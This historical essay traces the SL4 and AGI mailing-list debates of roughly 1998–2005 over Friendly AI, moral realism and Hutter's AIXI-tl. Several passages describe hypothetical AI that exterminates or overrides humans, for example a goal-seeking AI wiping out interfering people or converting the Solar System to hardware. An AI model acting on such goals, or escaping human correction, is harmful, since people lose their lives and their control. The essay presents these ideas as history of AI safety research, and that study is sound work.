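# The SL4 mailing list in 2003: Yudkowsky's change of mind and the disputes over safe AI

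## What was the SL4 list, and what did Yudkowsky believe before 2003?

SL4 was an internet mailing list about the most radical consequences of future technology, above all machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, started it in early 2000, when he was twenty. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to July of that year. Yudkowsky worked for SIAI, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When he started the list, he believed that someone should build a superintelligent machine as fast as possible. By 2003 he had given up that view, and he and his critics were using the list to argue about what would make such a machine safe.

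SL4 stands for "shock level four", a level on a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank ideas about the future by how much they startle people. Nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, is at level three. Level four includes the Singularity, a word he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge and used for the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. According to *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a short notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, readers could find their own level by asking which one they could face with "calm acceptance". Lower levels should then seem boring and higher ones flaky.

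*My recollection of how this all got started*, a former member's much later memoir, describes SL4 as an offshoot of Extropians. Extropians was an older list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) had already announced a restricted list whose subscribers he approved one by one. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a February 2002 invitation to an online chat, Yudkowsky warned people that discussion on the list usually favored advanced topics over the basics.

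Yudkowsky's main opponents in the disputes of 2003 were Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had been chief technology officer of Webmind and was by then building a system called Novamente. His goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of problems that people can, whereas most AI programs do one job. The term was still new. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, for which Schmidhuber (2003) wrote *The New AI*. Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, wanted to teach machines to make people happy by using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect more of a reward signal. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, was still pressing Yudkowsky about reinforcement on SL4 three years later.

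Goertzel and Yudkowsky were trading comments on the list by October 2000, so LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, must be slightly off in dating SL4 to "around 2001". Yudkowsky (2000) described their disagreement in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*. Goertzel pictured an AI that grew more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself very quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human), which the list came to call a hard takeoff. He hoped to persuade Goertzel of this, or at least to get him to agree that a designer should prepare for it.

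### The case for building it fast

Yudkowsky had worked out his reasons for expecting a fast rise in AI intelligence before SL4 existed. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the progress of a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code, using three quantities: intelligence, computing power, and efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. A gain in intelligence lets the program improve its code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again. Whether this cycle continues depends on the slope *de/di*, where *e* is efficiency and *i* is intelligence. If the slope is close to zero, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the program gets stuck. The process sustains itself if each gain in intelligence leads to an equal or larger one.

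Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would stall somewhere below human level until it understood its own architecture, then quickly surpass humans. The transhumanist philosopher Max More had doubted this jump. Yudkowsky agreed that More had a good point in noting that all humans operate at about the same level, which might be where any mind stalls. But he replied that human brains do not redesign themselves, so their common level shows little about a program that can. He thought a machine could stay at human level for ten years at most. He based none of this on measurement, and he subtitled the essay a series of educated guesses.

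If the rise was going to be that quick, a small group could bring it about, so Yudkowsky treated the date as a target rather than a forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed for 2010, or preferably 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and wanted a superintelligence built first to prevent this. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued against holding nanotechnology back, because a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and laws against one technology would spread to others, including AI. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and he argued that an intelligence could at least have a conscience.

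Delay also meant more ordinary deaths. Yudkowsky counted 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, and he expected a superintelligence to be able to end death from old age. He added that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way.

Winning the race would help only if the resulting machine was better than the war it forestalled. To argue that it would be, Yudkowsky held in *Singularity Analysis* that moral questions are questions of truth, and that a superintelligence would get them right as it would get physics right. An AI would start with provisional goals. As it grew and rewrote itself, any goal its programmers had put in without a deeper justification would have to survive every revision, and would be lost for good if it failed once. But the AI would arrive again at any goal with a sound reason behind it each time it worked the matter through. Yudkowsky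 gave an 85% chance that, at least in an AI designed by humans, there was a point beyond which the rational goals were certain to win.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know that an objective morality exists. He gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that a superintelligence would find that all goals have zero value and become inactive. But he thought he could leave that case out of his planning. Let *p* be the probability that some things really are valuable, and *V(a)* the value of an action *a* if they are. The expected value of the action is then *p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero for every action, so the ranking of actions is the same for every *p* above zero. He could therefore act as if there were a true morality, in which case the machine would find it.

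The argument's weak point is that it assigns zero value to the case where there is no objective morality. That is right only if nothing can matter unless it matters objectively. If people's lives still matter to people in that case, a machine indifferent to those lives would be a real loss, and the second term no longer drops out.

Yudkowsky did not promise that anyone would survive the creation of a superintelligence. He said in 1998 that he had no idea what the true goals were, and that the ultimate good might require "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". In *The Singularitarian Principles* he called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity". He wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one might still be a goal that all humanity could share, since dying to bring about something better was less pointless than dying of old age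 or in a nanotechnological war.

### The exchange with Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), disputed the moral premise on the Extropians list in December 1998. He observed that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but said it might not be motivated to act on that knowledge. He concluded that builders should give a superintelligence strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

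Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the builders might choose the wrong values, and that the values they chose might conflict with what the AI itself came to see as right, in which case it might remove the source of the conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described how a rigid definition could lead the machine to keep people alive for trillions of years but forbid them to change, even to relieve their boredom, until they went mad. Small errors in the first formulation would either cancel out or build on one another, he thought, and nobody could tell in advance which. He said the programmers should tell the AI to seek correct answers, "not a particular set of answers".

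He also estimated that forcing values on the AI had perhaps a 1% chance of leading to a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought people who later enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints, which reduced the chance by another factor of 100, to one in ten thousand.

Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb but wanted exceptions. He thought it wise to take as many precautions as time allowed before a superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky answered that delay always did harm, though circumstances could change how much.

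Then Bostrom said that people would want a guarantee that the machines would be kind, whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky replied that guaranteeing this would be immoral, "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death". This follows from his premises. If the true morality requires kindness to humans, the guarantee is unnecessary, because a superintelligence will be kind without anyone forcing it. If morality requires something else, forcing the machine to be kind makes it do wrong on an enormous scale.

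Yudkowsky's argument depends on the step that Bostrom had questioned, from knowing what is right to wanting to do it, but his message does not justify that step. The stability argument in *Singularity Analysis* comes closer, but it assumes that a mind will drop a goal if it finds no justification for it, which is already an assumption about what the mind wants. A machine that cared only about its goal would have no reason to look for a justification. Yudkowsky's example of the rigid definition of "human" is a strong argument against simple rules, but it supports his own proposal less well, since somebody would also have to turn "seek the correct answers" into code. He seems to have been aware of some of these problems. He wrote that he hoped and prayed the process would converge on the right answers, because otherwise he had no idea where it would end up.

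### Friendly AI as a design problem

By the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky was less sure. In the revised text of *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 19 April 2001, he recalled once being certain that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now called that "probably true" and said it was unknown whether such ethics would look to people like kindness and love. He still refused to hope for a happy future that went against the ultimate good. But if there turned out to be no ultimate good, a case his earlier reasoning had counted as zero, a happy future for humanity was the meaning he would choose.

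His technical work had changed too. In May 2000 he announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his 179-kilobyte plan for a seed AI (Foresight Institute, 2000). In September he interrupted that work to write what he expected to be a small companion paper on making such an AI friendly, but it took eight months. When he circulated the draft in April 2001, he wrote in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that it was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of the plan (Yudkowsky, 2001).

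The finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) came out on 15 June. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Because the definition also covers far more advanced systems, Yudkowsky placed two restrictions on the designer. No safeguard may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail once the AI outgrew those limits. The designer should also prudently assume that nobody can hold the AI in check by force. Goertzel, soon to be his opponent, wrote a blurb for the opening page calling the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

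The main idea of the design is that the AI should treat its programmers' description of a good goal as evidence of what they were aiming at, and be able to correct that description. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller there would adopt the shared aim, find out which side was safer, and direct the cars to it, even though nobody had told it which side to choose. He applied the same idea to mistakes about the aims themselves. A perfect Friendly AI does the Friendly thing even if one programmer has misdescribed it, and a "truly perfect" one does so even if all of them have. If someone later wrote a better book based on a different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to follow it. He added that any real Friendly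 AI should be sensitive to what its programmers intended, including their intention that it not depend on them forever.

As in the reply to Bostrom, the AI is still meant to find better answers than its makers had. But Yudkowsky had changed his mind about where it should start. In 1998 he saw human wishes as a contamination to keep out of the AI, whereas by 2001 he wanted it to start from them, and he treated getting them in properly as an engineering task that might fail.

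He was confident that it would not fail in the crude ways others feared. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had remarked that a machine set to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering. In October 2000 Yudkowsky took this as a sign that Minsky had not got very far. *Creating Friendly AI* tells a similar story, in which an AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied there that the story alarms people only because they know the behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgement they use to see this might need no compromise in its design. Giving an AI that understanding is most of the difficulty. The reply also doesn't resolve Bostrom's point, since an AI could understand that judgement completely and still not be motivated by it.

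Yudkowsky still planned to build AI quickly. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding, he dropped the idea of an open-source project with an industry around it. Instead, a private research team would write the seed AI in three stages, and might need fewer resources than he had thought. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign on its headings for regulation and relinquishment (deliberately giving up a technology) and a plus sign on its heading for selective support. The new design also made building quickly easier to defend, because if the AI could repair its programmers' mistakes about its goals, they did not have to get those goals right before they began.

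## What did Yudkowsky take back, and what did Bayesian probability change?

By early 2003 Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligent machine would be good of its own accord, or that he was ready to build one. He described this change in a series of essays nearly six years later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the turning point to "late 2002", when he considered what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had run them, and concluded that they would have killed everyone.

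In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays, he traced the realisation to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot centred on a physical effect that was neither a mind nor a product of evolution, but forced events towards one outcome. He already knew of two things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and a third example made him ask what they had in common. He concluded that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

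On this view, an AI consists of a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. The AI pursues whatever scores highest, and nothing in it checks whether the goal is good. Yudkowsky now thought his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain why, and a reader complained about the omission. The likely reason is that the design had the AI try to find out what was truly valuable and meanwhile gather the means of pursuing it, so if it never found an answer, it would never stop gathering.

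### Dating the change

Yudkowsky wrote that he was unsure of the order of these events, "let alone what year", and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. One reader who remembered the period thought most of the events had happened about a year earlier.

Messages from the time provide a partial check on Yudkowsky's later account. In early 2003 he wrote to Goertzel on the AGI mailing list, where several SL4 members also posted, that he had originally expected his theory to show that AI development was "pretty difficult to screw up". That would have let him relax or put his energy into ordinary AI work. "But it's just not true," he wrote. So he had changed his mind about how easily AI development could go wrong within months of the date he later gave.

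His messages from late 2002 are less conclusive. On 9 December he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and he offered his ideas to anyone willing to spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it. His institute worked on AI because he thought humanity was not attentive enough for that to happen, and because computers kept getting faster. A reader who quoted this message under Yudkowsky's essay could not tell whether he wrote it before or after the realisation, and it is consistent with either.

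Yudkowsky seems to have settled the moral question slightly later. In an online exchange many years afterwards, he said that in 2003 he had definitely rejected the idea that some facts would motivate any mind that knew them. On 29 December 2004, he admitted on SL4 that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He recalled that his parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had set him up to make the opposite mistake about machines.

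His doubts had begun by 2001, so the change was more gradual than the 2008 essays make it seem. He plausibly gave up his plan in late 2002, but the evidence for that date is his own recollection.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Yudkowsky gave up his plan to go ahead at full speed. He had built careful arguments for accepting the risk of a basic mistake, but in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that the possibility of such a mistake had never been real to him. In 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a precaution. He compared himself to a teenager who agrees that car accidents kill people but still doesn't wear a seat belt. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

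He also stopped saying that he was ready to write code. He thought this lowered his standing, because other AGI researchers respected people who had a program, or at least wanted money to write one, and had no category for someone who was still working out how. Goertzel disagreed in a comment under the essay, pointing out that this activity was commonly called theoretical AI research and that a fair share of academics did it.

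By December 2004 Yudkowsky had turned his new caution into working rules. He wrote that he would use only algorithms whose success he could explain, fit them all into one complete theory, and avoid changes to the AI's own code that were only probably right. He admitted that he missed being able to "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem".

Yudkowsky still aimed to build a Friendly AI and still believed in a hard takeoff. He had stopped hurrying, but in the same message he said that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else hacked together a machine that improved itself, which he thought was easier.

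Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this problem in the comments in 2008. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness before building AGI would probably come second and have no effect on the future. He also thought that people working without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was itself AGI research, with the unstable solutions ruled out, and that nobody could see what the problem required while watching their rivals.

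That partly answers the worry about working in the abstract, but not the one about time. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, gave Legg a better answer, that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. This is right, but a plan that would end well still has to be completed before someone else's bad one.

### Probability as law

Yudkowsky's new standard for AI design came from probability theory. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E* has come in:

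*P(H|E)* = *P(E|H)* × *P(H)* / *P(E)*

*P(H)*, the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. *P(E|H)* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *P(E)* is the probability of seeing it at all.

In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled discovering that he was a "Bayesian" through a puzzle. A mathematician with two children mentions, without being asked, that at least one is a boy, and the problem is to find the probability that both are boys. Before she speaks, the probability of two boys is 1/4, of one of each 1/2, and of two girls 1/4. If she has two boys and volunteers such a remark, she has to say "boy". If she has one of each, she could equally well have said "at least one is a girl", so she says "boy" half the time. The total probability of hearing "boy" is therefore 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2, and the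 probability that she has two boys, given that she said "boy", is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

Suppose instead that someone asks her, "Is at least one a boy?" and she says yes. A mother of one boy and one girl now has to say yes. The total probability of a yes is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so the probability of two boys falls to 1/3. She has conveyed the same fact, but it is different evidence because of how she came to state it.

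The person who set Yudkowsky the puzzle in its first form told him that orthodox statistics gives 1/3 for that form too, by striking out the impossible cases and counting the rest, and that the chance of the mother choosing one remark over another was too subjective to use. Yudkowsky answered that leaving this chance out amounts to assuming that it is 1. He was right, though his own 1/2 is also an assumption. If a mother of a boy and a girl says "boy" with probability *q*, the answer is 1/(1 + 2*q*), and Bayes' theorem does not give the value of *q*.

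In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* to teach Bayesian reasoning to people who had met the formula and found it baffling. It was online by 10 May, when he linked to it in a message to Hibbard. Its main example is a breast cancer test. Of 10,000 women screened, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, and most people guess far higher.

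At first Yudkowsky regarded the theorem as one good tool among many. He was collecting methods for building an AI, and this one worked in a surprising number of cases. He then read about experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who measured people's errors of judgement against the Bayesian answer. But he gave most of the credit for changing his view to *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

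Jaynes derived the rules of probability from a few requirements on consistent reasoning, such as that two valid ways of solving a problem must give the same answer. He would solve a problem by several routes to show that they agreed, then find the illegitimate step in a published solution that gave a different answer. Anyone who broke the rules would end up in paradox, and anyone who approximated them because the full calculation required too much computation would do less well than was possible, even with a good reason for approximating.

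Yudkowsky compared this with the plans for Friendly AI that other researchers gave him, often made up on the spot when he asked, no two of which were alike. When the researchers said they saw no reason a plan would fail, he thought they were only reporting their own ignorance, and that his old designs were no better. He dropped those designs and began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that reasons about itself and rewrites itself. From then on he wanted to be able to say of any design that it was "the only correct way you can do this (and why)".

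### Does one theory of inference give one safe design?

On 10 May 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that non-Bayesian reasoning was almost exactly like a perpetual motion machine, except that it appeared to be mathematically, not just physically, impossible. He added that he could be wrong. The comparison is good, but it counts against the idea of a single correct design. All engines must obey the laws of thermodynamics, but engineers have built many kinds, including some that exploded.

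Jaynes's single right answer is for a given set of priors and evidence. An AI also needs a goal, and Bayes' theorem doesn't contain one. Two machines with the same priors and evidence will reach the same beliefs, but one might use them to cure diseases and the other to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's own account of optimization implies this, since he thought an optimizer would steer the future anywhere, given the right utility function. Decision theory specifies how a machine should choose once it has a utility function, but somebody has to supply that function. Because no computer can carry out the full Bayesian calculation for a problem of realistic size, designers also have to approximate it, which they can do in many ways.

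So the demand that a designer be able to explain why a design is safe carries over, but the uniqueness does not. That demand would be just as reasonable if there were ten safe designs. Yudkowsky did not really claim more than this. He wrote that if he mastered his subject as Jaynes had mastered probability, it was "at least imaginable" that he could build a Friendly AI and survive.

Hibbard (2003) doubted that Bayesian reasoning was enough even for intelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, he argued that reasoning has to grow out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, "not the other way around", and cited a passage of *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard answered the next day that the passage described a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement learning, which does not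 show that learning emerges from reasoning. He said that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about different things. A mathematician may be able to derive a learning rule from Bayes' theorem even if animals learned for hundreds of millions of years before any of them reasoned. Hibbard also had some reason to complain, because he had called Bayesian reasoning insufficient and Yudkowsky answered as if he had called it wrong.

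### Where would an AI's morality come from?

In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was building superintelligences because he had no clue what the objective morality was. The plan would work only if an objective morality existed, a superintelligence would discover it, and discovering it would make the superintelligence act on it.

Yudkowsky revised his belief in moral truth rather than dropping it. In November 2002, in a dispute on the Extropians list about absolute right and wrong, he asked why people hear "it is morally wrong" as a different statement from "I and most people disapprove", and why the first seems to call for a law and the second only for a frown. The following month he compared morality with truth. People sometimes stop believing a thing, and they sometimes stop approving of one, so he asked what changes their minds. If "wrong" meant only "disapproved of", they would have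 nothing to find out. Years later he still said that happiness is objectively important, but he had come to think that some minds would not find this truth compelling.

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalled assuming that a generic superintelligence was bound to reach the right answer about morality because it was so intelligent. He had avoided thinking too hard about where it would get the procedure for finding that answer. The assumption led to a regress, because if the programmers could not write the procedure into the first AI, the first AI could not write it into its successor either.

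In early 2003 he went further, arguing to Goertzel that an AI people would call morally optimal contains a "critical program or critical string", information that intelligence alone will not produce. He argued that this string is too long to arise by chance, so it can come only from existing humans or from a rerun of human evolution too exact for anyone to carry out. He added that an AI that merely left people alive to regret its design for a billion years would not be much easier to build. More strings would work for that, and they could be shorter, but they would still be too long to arise by chance. In 1998 he had wanted to keep human wishes out of the machine, but now he thought humans were the only practical source of the information it needed.

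If the premises are right, so is the arithmetic. A random process produces a given string of *n* bits with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for a hundred bits is less than one in 10³⁰. But Yudkowsky didn't estimate the string's length, and he admitted that the claim rested on a theory he had not written down. Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem, but said that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel should check the conclusions he could and use them to decide how far to trust the rest.

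Even if the premises hold, the argument rules out less than Yudkowsky needed. Goertzel planned to raise the AI and teach it morality, not leave its morality to chance, and a human teacher already carries the string. To show that this would fail, Yudkowsky had to argue that informal teaching loses or garbles what it passes on and that the teacher would not notice.

The question came up again in May on SL4 and the AGI list, during discussion of Hibbard's critique. On 14 May Durant Schoon, a list member defending Yudkowsky, argued that an AI should understand where its values come from. If someone tampered with them, he said, the AI could then reconstruct them from basic principles and from information about humans and the world, whereas it could not repair values that a programmer had simply fixed.

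Hibbard replied two days later that this would not work, "because values can only be derived from other values." He argued that any intelligent machine will model the world, including how value systems arise and what effects they have, but that it can prefer one system to another only by a standard that is itself a value. So however long the AI reflects, it still relies on the base values it started with. The institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so in his view they did not specify the base values.

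Hibbard was right about the logic, which is close to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. An AI could learn exactly what people care about and remain indifferent to it. Yudkowsky later found the same regress in his own early thinking, and the critical string argument depends on it. Part of Schoon's proposal still holds, though. The base value could be an instruction to find out what people value and act on that, rather than a finished list, and an AI with this aim could repair a damaged list by studying people. Hibbard's point is that someone has to give the AI this aim, in terms precise enough for a machine.

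Yudkowsky largely conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* lacked precision. In his message of 10 May he called it "confessedly incomplete" and said that a finished theory would have to use only physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations it knew how to perform. But he wanted to fill the gap without fixing the AI's values, so that it would have the human capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". He pointed out that women and black people could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and said that people of the future would almost certainly find his own time barbaric too.

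In 1998 Bostrom had questioned the premise that knowing what is moral would move a machine to act on it. Yudkowsky answered it most plainly in February 2004, after a member suggested that an AI making paperclips might reflect on what they are for and switch to something better. Yudkowsky asked what that would matter "from the perspective of a mind that only wants paperclips". Goertzel took a middle position the same month. He thought the Friendly AI ethic reasonably good, but expected that an AI would also need grounding in a broader "Principle of Joyous Growth" for its ethics to stay stable while it rewrote itself.

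Marc Geddes, another member, kept defending the old view. In May 2004, in *More musings*, he wrote that as people improved their minds they would see ever sharper images of a "Universal Morality". In August 2005, in *Geddes's final hurrah*, he offered several proofs. The most interesting starts from the fact that a mind with limited computing power cannot try every line of argument, so it needs rules of thumb to choose between them. Geddes called these rules value judgements, citing the way mathematicians speak of an elegant proof. He concluded that because harder problems need more of these judgements, intelligence becomes indistinguishable from morality beyond some level.

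The argument uses "value" in two senses. Judging that a line of attack looks promising means predicting what will work, and a machine devoted to paperclips would need to do that very well. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky later named Geddes among the people who dream of a moral principle that any AI must reach by itself. He called the idea's hold on those who reinvent it "terrifying" and "unhealthy", and he had once reinvented it himself.

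## Did the AIXI-tl puzzle show that AGI builders should wait?

Yudkowsky's puzzle exposed a real gap in a mathematical theory of intelligence, but it did not show that AGI builders should wait. For that he needed a separate argument, about mistakes that stay hidden until an AI is too powerful to correct. He put both to Goertzel on the AGI mailing list in early 2003. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus Hutter, 2000) had presented the theory, which defines an ideal reward-seeking agent called AIXI. On his web page for the paper, Hutter dates the list's discussion of it to 2002 and 2003. It is unclear whether any of the exchange also appeared on SL4.

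### How AIXI and AIXI-tl choose

Hutter gave a fuller account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), which is dated 17 January 2003 and was written for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats the world as an unknown computer program that turns its actions into observations and rewards.

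To choose an action, AIXI keeps every program that would have produced its whole history so far, given its past actions. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count more. For each possible action, it then computes the weighted average of the total reward these programs predict up to some time horizon, assuming it will keep choosing actions the same way. It takes the action with the highest average.

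Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so their shares of the total weight are 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that the shorter predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and 0 for leaving it alone, while the longer predicts 0 for pressing it and 5 for leaving it alone. AIXI presses the lever, because the expected reward is 8/9 for pressing it and 5/9 for leaving it alone.

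No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce an output. Hutter's computable substitute, AIXI-tl, searches a finite set of programs, which are candidate decision-makers rather than theories of the world. Each must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXI-tl checks every possible proof up to a fixed length, and keeps the programs that provably never overstate their expected reward.
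2. It discards any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most *t* steps. A program that fails to finish counts as expecting zero.
4. It copies the action of whichever program states the highest expected reward.

There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. Even if *l* is only 100 bits, each cycle requires more than 10³⁰ program runs.

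Hutter claimed that AIXI-tl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the same limits of time and length. But the theorem behind this claim covers only programs whose estimates have a short enough proof, a limitation he pointed out himself. It also ranks programs by their own estimates of reward, not by the reward they would collect. A program that acts well but has no proof of how well can only give an estimate of zero, so AIXI-tl ranks at least as high regardless of what the two would actually earn.

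Goertzel took Hutter's work seriously as theory. In November 2002 he told the AGI list that if one defines intelligence as maximising some function of a system's behaviour, the main task left in creating AGI is to work within limited memory and time. He did not think AIXI-tl was a practical way to build anything. Yudkowsky thought the problem was in AIXI's decision process itself, so that even unlimited computing power would not fix it.

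### The game against an exact copy

Yudkowsky told the list that some physically possible problems were easy for people but in principle beyond AIXI. Goertzel answered that he could not see why and did not believe it. Yudkowsky then offered a challenge he considered fair. It measured success by reward alone, so Friendliness was irrelevant. He said a human upload (a person's mind running as a program) would beat AIXI-tl on this task while staying within the limits *t* and *l*, using reasoning that AIXI-tl could not carry out.

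Before Yudkowsky revealed the task, Shane Legg guessed that it involved Gödel's theorem. He suggested that AIXI might have to judge a series of mathematical statements, some true but unprovable within a given formal system. Yudkowsky said this would not work because, after a few punishments for wrong answers, AIXI-tl would learn whatever rule the examiner used to call statements true. He expected it to do far better than people.

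His actual example was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player faces an exact copy of itself. The two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The upload reasons that its copy will think the same thoughts and reach the same decision. It can therefore get only 3 or 1, so it cooperates and gets 3.

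AIXI-tl cannot take that step. If it treats the other player as a separate part of the world that will cooperate with some probability *p*, cooperating has an expected reward of 3*p*. Defecting has an expected reward of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. The copy does the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

AIXI-tl also can't find out what its copy will do by running it, because each program inside AIXI-tl has only *t* steps and one cycle of AIXI-tl takes about 2ˡ times as long. AIXI faces a more basic obstacle, since its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable. For AIXI-tl the obstacle is time. Its code is short (by Hutter's theorem its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits), so *The Problem with AIXI*, a later dialogue written from Yudkowsky's side, is not quite right that AIXI-tl fails because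 it is too big to be among its own small programs. AIXI-tl can't simulate its copy, but it might still work out something about it, because a program can sometimes prove things about a calculation it has no time to run.

The case also falls outside the assumptions of Hutter's theorem. In his model, agent and environment are two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes and cannot access each other's working memory, and the theorem compares agents that face the same environment. In the copy game, changing the player also changes the opponent, since the upload plays an upload and AIXI-tl plays AIXI-tl. A one-line program that always cooperates would also get 3 against its own copy, without being intelligent. So the upload's higher score does not contradict the theorem, but it does count against treating AIXI-tl as the best possible agent in a world where copies of a program can meet.

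Over many rounds, AIXI may learn to cooperate. The copies run the same calculation on the same inputs, so they always make the same move, and each gets 3 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. A very short program can model this world by giving a reward of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The program is wrong about the mechanism, because neither copy's move causes the other's, but its predictions are always correct. Once it holds more than half the total weight, cooperating has the higher expected reward in the next round, even if all the other programs predict a partner who cooperates whatever AIXI does.

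The players could still get stuck defecting, because after a run of mutual defection, "the other player always defects" fits the history as well as the short program does. But suppose these are the only two programs left and there are 100 rounds to go. A player who tries cooperating once loses 1 if the other player always defects. If the short program is right, cooperating from then on gains 2 a round, or 200 in all. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the short program has more than 1/201 of the weight. Both copies would try it in the same round and see that it worked. AIXI-tl could do the same if one of its programs could prove a suitable estimate.

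The puzzle is therefore strongest for a single round, or for tasks where the copies must do different things and no such simple rule fits. But Yudkowsky thought the game was only the easiest case to describe. He said that AIXI could not handle "Golden correlations", an idea he had explained to just two other people, and that the other problems this caused would be much harder to explain.

There is also a dispute about whether the upload is right to cooperate. In causal decision theory, an agent chooses based on what its choice will cause. The upload's choice has no effect on the copy, so the upload should defect. In evidential decision theory, an agent makes the choice that would be the best news about the world. News that the upload had cooperated would mean that its copy had too, so the upload should cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues,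 including Hutter, 2025) supports the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

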